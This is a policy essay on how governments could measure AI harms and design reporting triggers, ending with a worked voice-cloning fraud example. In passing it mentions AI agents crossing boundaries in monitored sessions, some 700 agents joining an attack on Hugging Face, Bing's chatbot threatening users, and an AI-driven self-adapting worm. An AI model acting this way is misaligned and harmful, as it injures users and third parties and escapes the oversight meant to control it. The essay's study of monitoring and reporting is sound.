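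Earlier voluntary arrangements offer little reassurance. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A year ago it was unclear how the companies were using the agreement.

### The case for narrow duties

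Legislators had reasons for setting the thresholds high. In SB 53, they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leading developers. A broad reporting duty also produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's monitors check ten million agent sessions a month and wrongly flag one in every thousand. If an agent crosses a boundary in one session in a million, the monitors will raise about 10,000 false alarms for ten real cases. If one person can check 400 alerts a month, the company needs about 25 people to find the real cases. If the company forwarded every alert, the regulator would need those people instead.

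Sidhu and colleagues warn that as monitoring grows, it may become harder to keep alerts sensitive without creating a burden of frequent alerts. Automated alerts would also miss some incidents. In a study of AI cloud services that they cite, people rather than monitors reported 38 percent of incidents. Regulators also haven't agreed on how to count incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a law has to specify whether that counts as one incident or 700.

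Confidentiality is the strongest argument for caution. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that the same details would help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. If everything in a report could end up in court, lawyers would write it, and engineers elsewhere would learn little from it. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, but officials can pass them to other agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can fine the company. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason not to report.

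These arguments support limiting what companies must report, but not waiting for a death. The federal definition of a control incident already excludes trivial events and actions that an outside attacker directed. A law could require reports of significant control incidents and leave minor ones to a voluntary channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, examines how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. GovAI goes further and recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

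Matias and Zhang add that developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens after someone else downloads them. They want reports from the whole supply chain, including businesses that deploy agents. This would extend reporting duties to many more companies, including much smaller ones, and the burden on them is a serious objection. Matias and Zhang suggest building shared infrastructure to make reporting cheap.

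Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from the reports. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. If California's first report lists no incidents, readers will not know whether companies had none, failed to notice them or did not report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

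## Whether measurement must come before the trigger

Any government that waits for observed harm will have the same difficulty with a low count as California's readers would with an empty report. One answer is to build the means of measuring harm before relying on a harm trigger. The argument for doing so has four steps:

- A harm trigger needs a count, because it acts when harm reaches a stated level.
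- When victims stay silent, blame the wrong cause or cannot see the injury, nobody can produce a reliable count without reporting duties, surveys and exposure data.
- Markets and volunteers will not supply these.
- Anyone who favours waiting for observed harm should therefore favour building measurement first.

The conclusion that measurement must come first applies only to people who would support regulation once the harm appeared. Someone who opposes AI regulation whatever the evidence has no reason to object if the trigger is never met. Someone who wants evidence before regulating but opposes collecting it is supporting a rule that may never take effect. A government could still act before it has good data if it already has enough reason to.

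### Support from both camps

Casper and colleagues think a government that wants evidence-based AI policy should begin by producing evidence. They propose 15 measures, nine of which require developers to document things such as what a model is for, how much computing power they have, or how they would shut a model down. Two more concern the use of those documents: one would make them public with sensitive parts removed, and the other would let courts compare a developer's records with those of its rivals. The other four are government AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

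A check of seven jurisdictions in February 2025 found that the EU had adopted nine of the measures and parts of five others. The US federal government and the United Kingdom had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since added incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Almost all of these measures collect information from developers, which is a weakness if the aim is to count harm. None would fund a survey of the public, so they would miss fraud victims who never complained. Labels are meant to help investigators recognise AI-generated material, but a label on a cloned voice would help only if someone had recorded the call and the criminal had used software that adds labels.

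Some people who want more evidence before regulation have reached similar conclusions. In 2024, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues objected that the article's recommendations were too vague to act on, and that five of the 17 had not disclosed industry ties. By then, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and asked three academics for a study to guide California, and Bommasani became one of its two lead writers.

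Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take no position on any bill, but they are more specific than the earlier article. They treat simulation and scientific prediction as evidence alongside observed harm, since we can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They also recommend an adverse-event reporting system like those drug regulators use. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The state would start with a short list of harms, because broad lists have sometimes buried the important reports. It would extend the list as reports revealed new problems, and pass each report to the agency responsible for that field.

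They expect companies and others to underreport even where the law requires reports, and cite low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They think reporting systems work best where companies and regulators both want to find the problem. That describes aviation better than voice cloning, where the company that sells the software loses nothing when a stranger is defrauded.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas call for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Financial accounting is already standardised and independently verified. According to *Financial Assurance* (2024) by NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, one body writes the accounting standards and an independent,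 certified professional checks each business against them. Under a similar system for chatbots, one body would define a harmful reply, and outside professionals would check each company's count of such replies.

Gomez and colleagues also say definitions and data should come before triggers. prof serious and Lofgren, who both oppose early limits on AI, want monitoring too. So the main disagreement is over whether the law should require measurement, and what else should wait in the meantime.

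### Whether a trigger needs a count

Governments have often acted without first measuring the harm. Accounting Today's *Building the architecture before the crash* recounts that professional methods for checking a company's books existed before the stock market crash of 1929, but Congress made independent verification compulsory only afterwards. The crash was obvious without a survey. The Federal Communications Commission acted on even less evidence in February 2024, when it ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI-generated voices, weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake voice of President Biden.

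A few vivid cases can replace a count when the injury is conspicuous and its cause is plain, as with thalidomide. The argument for measuring first should therefore apply only to harms that are hard to see or whose cause is unclear. Most of the AI harms that worry legislators are of this kind, but a government that insisted on statistics for every harm would have reacted more slowly to Grok's images.

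For the less visible harms, even an accurate count of incidents may not be enough, because officials also need to know how often people are exposed to the AI systems involved. Santoro (2026) shows in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that this can be hard to measure. An estimated 99 percent of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because neither employers nor software vendors have to disclose this.

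Hospitals record injuries more carefully than most institutions, yet Santoro finds three plausible ways to measure their use of AI: counting every output a system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient whose care involves AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital treats 1,000 patients, that its systems produce 200 outputs and inform 20 decisions per patient, and that ten patients are injured. The rate is one injury per 20,000 outputs, one per 2,000 decisions or one per 100 patients. A legal threshold has no definite meaning until the legislature chooses one of these measures. None of the three rates shows that AI caused the injuries, which would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

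### Why companies and volunteers do not fill the gap

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) points out that AI companies do not bear the cost of harms that spread across society, so they have little reason to spend money preventing them. They have little reason to measure them either. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid recording possible faults. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's advice that an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help the other side in court. When users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

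OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions, since both have voluntarily published figures on users in distress or at risk of distorted beliefs. However, each company chose its own definitions and when to publish. Gomez and colleagues call such figures point-in-time research snapshots, but a trigger would need a continuous series.

Insurers have a reason to measure AI risks well, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but so far some have preferred to avoid the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to claims involving AI, according to Santoro. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that an insurance market could emerge once independent verification existed. If that is right, insurers would rely on other people's measurements before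 they produced their own.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many independent researchers who volunteer to look for flaws in AI systems never report what they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same flaw. They have little legal protection and no central body to report to. Bommasani and colleagues add that many companies' terms of service forbid the testing that safety researchers do, so they risk a ban or a lawsuit. Legal protection would help volunteers report flaws in models, which they can find by testing a chatbot at home. It would do much less to detect fraud or dependence on chatbots, because that can mean interviewing 50,000 people, which volunteers can't do.

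Markets can produce good data on harm when the firms that hold the records also bear the losses. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to refund most victims of bank transfer scams, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. That gives them a reason to count these scams carefully. The claim that markets will not measure harm is true of AI companies under present law, but a legislature could change that either by requiring reports or by making the companies bear the losses.

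### Measurement as an excuse

Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret helping the company cast doubt on the dangers of smoking: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". A government that decided to measure first could end up waiting for data instead of harm. Leaded petrol is a warning, since almost 50 years passed between the 1925 committee's call for more research and the US government's phase-down.

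The demand for exposure data could work the same way. Analysts can always find a better denominator, and a company facing a rule has an incentive to encourage the search. Some lawyers doubt that information does much good by itself. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) argues that audits and assessments can mask risks, and that organisations change their behaviour when they face legal standards and enforceable limits. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a related worry, "transparency washing", in which companies disclose a great deal but nothing improves.

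These objections are good reasons to set a deadline for measurement and to say in advance what the results will lead to, but weak reasons to skip measurement. In 1925 nobody set a date for the answer, and the people gathering the evidence worked for the manufacturers. A public survey with a fixed end date would have avoided both problems.

### Cost and privacy

Estimates of the cost of measurement vary widely with its scope. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, will need billions of dollars over ten years to run a mandatory reporting system for cyberattacks. NHTSA's crash reports require the equivalent of about ten full-time employees from companies. Critics of regulation often quote figures like those in Brookings' *The Global AI Race*, which puts the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at €400,000 a company and projects a 20 percent fall in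 European AI investment over five years. Those projections cover the whole Act, so they are a poor guide to the cost of reporting alone. Brookings is more persuasive on who bears the cost, since any paperwork is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google.

In the earlier example, the trigger fired 5.8 years late, after victims had lost about $8 billion. Suppose that spending $100 million a year on measurement for six years would have let it fire on time. The $600 million would have paid for itself if the resulting rule prevented about 8 percent of the losses. If the technology had turned out to be harmless, the government would have spent the money to learn that it needed no rule. That knowledge has some value, though probably less than $600 million for a minor product. A general survey that covers many harms spreads the cost better than a separate system for each.

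The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. Bommasani and colleagues say that most of the information they want from developers contains no personal data, but that detailed records of use are an exception. Researchers need those records, ideally linked to medical ones, to measure how chatbots affect mental health. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a leak could do more damage than some of the harms the records would reveal. One way to reduce the risk is to collect only totals, as the FDA's Sentinel system does. Surveys avoid most of the problem, because people can decline to answer.

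### Gaming the count

Companies that expect a count of harms to lead to regulation will try to keep it low. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking and released a different one. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and many have concluded that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders should be able to check any quantity a rule depends on.

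Even an honest audit can measure the wrong thing. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) discuss the hospital software that an audit might well have certified even though it predicted costs instead of illness. They want auditors to ask who set the software's goal and who gains from it. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public.

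The best defence against manipulated figures is to use sources that the regulated companies do not control. A maker of voice-cloning software can keep poor records of misuse, but it cannot change what victims tell an interviewer or what a bank sees in its own accounts. Independent sources also make cheating visible, because a company that reports less misuse while surveys find more will have to explain the difference.

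### Harms too sudden to count

Some harms would arrive all at once, and a harm trigger would not help against them, however good the measurement. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even perfect measurement would have found no harm on those nine flights. Yet if every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would still have succeeded 39 percent of the time.

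Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are a closer parallel. Bommasani and colleagues recall that in 1988 a student released one that compromised 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that freely available AI models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find such a worm more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. No company runs it on its own servers, so nobody would have a log to inspect or a way to shut it down.

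Harm can also occur before a product has any users. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the models behind the incidents of summer 2026 had not been released. They cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. Surveys of the public would not have detected these incidents.

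For dangers like these, governments should not rely on a harm trigger, however good their statistics are. Measurement is still useful, but it should cover capabilities and near misses. Records of tens of thousands of failed experiments could show which safeguards break most often, if the companies shared them.

### Leaving it to existing agencies

In December 2024 a task force of the US House of Representatives proposed that agencies such as the FDA should regulate AI in their own fields and decide when new laws are necessary, according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*. Bommasani and colleagues partly agree, saying that existing powers could deal with many of the harms that a reporting system uncovered, and that checking those powers would reveal gaps in them.

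Critics answer that the gaps are already large. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government adds to a "regulatory debt" each time it regulates technology with a law written for another purpose, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators have some responsibility for AI but none coordinates the others. It also found that people often don't know that AI is being used in a way that affects them.

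The dispute is about who should act, and it has little bearing on whether anyone needs to measure harm. The FDA regulates AI in medical devices under long-standing laws, and it would still need to know how many patients those devices harm. Existing agencies could probably measure harm more cheaply, because they already run surveys and databases. The FTC could add questions about cloned voices to its next fraud survey without a new law.

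### Six ways to design a trigger

A legislature that accepts the case for measurement still has to decide how the data will lead to action. Each design below addresses a different failure of detection and introduces its own kind of error.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold corrected for undercounting | Underreporting and misattribution, once somebody has measured them | Acting years too early or too late if the correction is wrong |
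| Tolerance around a normal level | Misattribution and standing conditions | Accepting an existing harm as normal, or missing slow growth |
| Adding together related small incidents | Harm split into cases too small to report | Groups so broad that they always qualify, or so narrow that they never do |
| Near-miss trigger | Delay, and victims who hide their losses | Alarms that rise because safeguards are working |
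| Capability trigger | Every failure that depends on a victim noticing | Restricting products that would have hurt few people |
| Default date | Missing data of any kind | Imposing a rule because nobody could prove that harm was low |

Gomez and colleagues borrowed the tolerance design from banks' monitoring of fraud losses. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues note that banks could monitor fraud losses this way only after the international Basel II rules had given them common categories. They propose the same order for AI. Companies would first agree on what to count and then report it continuously. Regulators would set limits only after these steps. A limit could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a fixed level for a particular harm. If regulators skip the early steps, each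 company in effect chooses its own normal level.

A default date reverses the usual burden of proof. The legislature writes the rule now, sets a date for it to take effect, and cancels it if the data show by then that harm is low. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox has a similar structure but delays the technology instead of the rule, by making high-damage sectors wait until a set date to adopt AI.

### The designs applied to voice cloning

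Suppose Congress is considering a rule requiring voice-cloning services to confirm that people have agreed to have their voices copied. The rule would take effect once scams like the one against the grandmother cost Americans $100 million a year. The FBI linked a little over $5 million of losses from distress scams to AI in 2025, so a trigger based on that uncorrected figure would be far from met.

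A threshold based on true losses requires correcting the FBI figure for the share of losses that victims report and the share of AI-scam victims who mention AI when they report. If victims report 6.7 percent of losses, the rate that the FTC uses for losses of a few thousand dollars, and one in four mentions AI, the true loss is about $300 million and Congress should already have acted. If they report 14 percent and three in four mention AI, the true loss is about $48 million and Congress should wait. Nobody has measured how often victims recognise a cloned voice, so Congress would be guessing at the true loss. Police could estimate that rate from seized computers. If the computers showed which of 400 reported calls had used cloned voices, police could find the share of those victims who had mentioned AI to within roughly five to ten percentage points, depending on how many of the calls were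 cloned.

Officials could avoid the attribution problem by counting all family-emergency scams, with or without AI. If 10,000 succeeded each year and victims reported 5 percent of them, officials would receive about 42 reports a month, and that number would normally vary by up to 13 through chance. If voice cloning raised the number of successful scams by half, reports would rise to about 63 a month, and the increase would be clear almost at once. News coverage could cause the same jump, so officials would need to check whether people were reporting old events, as NHTSA did with Toyota.

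Whether a trigger fires can depend on the level it treats as normal. Suppose that a trigger fires when scams exceed the average of the previous three years by 50 percent. If scams grew by 20 percent a year, they would always be about 42 percent above that average, so the trigger would never fire, even though scams would grow sixfold in ten years. If the trigger used a fixed starting year instead, the same growth would set it off in the third year.

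California's law would not cover a $9,000 loss. A rule like DORA's would add related losses together. With a threshold of $100,000, twelve such losses traced to one voice-cloning service would be a reportable incident. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents by a shared technical fault, capability or context. Grouping by capability would put every cloned-voice scam in the country into one incident, which would always exceed the threshold. Grouping by fault would single out one company whose consent check had failed. The narrower group seems more useful, since it identifies someone who can fix the problem. But aggregation requires investigators to know which software the criminal used, and they rarely do.

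A trigger could count near misses, such as transfers that banks stop before the money leaves and calls where someone hangs up on a scammer posing as their grandson. People who hang up have nothing to be ashamed of, so they may talk more freely than victims. But if banks stop 100 of 1,000 attempted transfers one year and 400 of 1,000 the next, near misses quadruple while successful scams fall by a third. A trigger that counted only near misses would fire because the banks had improved. Officials should add near misses to successful scams and track total attempts, which don't change in this example.

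A capability trigger could rest on a laboratory test that plays cloned voices to people who know the speaker and records how many are fooled. The test needs no victims, and an outside laboratory could repeat it. It can also be done before a product goes on sale, whereas the number of users is known only after release. For voice cloning, the trigger would almost certainly have been met already, since criminals are using the software on victims' families. However, the test does not measure how much fraud a product causes, and the trigger would also cover companies that make voices for people who have lost their speech through illness. Covering these companies would be a tolerable error if the rule required only a consent check, which is a light burden for them, but a much worse one if the rule were a ban.

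Congress could pass the consent rule now, to take effect on 1 January 2029 unless an independent survey shows that losses are below $100 million a year. At $9,000 per victim, that limit equals about 11,000 victims a year, or one American adult in 24,000. If a survey of n people finds no victims, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so interviewers would need to question 72,000 people and find no victims to show that losses are below the limit. Even if true losses were only half the limit, a survey of that size would find at least one victim about four times in five, and the rule would take effect although losses were low. With a limit of $1 billion, 7,200 interviews without a victim would be enough.

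A default date works only if Congress sets a limit that a survey can test. Its main advantage is that it gives companies a reason to help pay for the survey. Under an ordinary harm trigger, a voice-cloning company benefits when nobody knows how much fraud its product causes, but under a default date it needs somebody to find out. The company should have no say in the survey's design, because it would have an equally strong reason to want questions in which victims don't recognise their own experience.

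Voice cloning is probably best handled by a default date for the consent rule and a tolerance on all family-emergency scams that prompts an investigation if they rise sharply before then. Neither depends on victims knowing that a voice was cloned, as long as the survey asks about every call from a supposed relative. The consent rule will not stop a criminal who runs downloaded software on his own computer, so some fraud will continue whatever Congress decides. The survey should therefore start well before 2029 and continue afterwards, because without figures from before the rule, nobody could tell whether it had reduced the scams.
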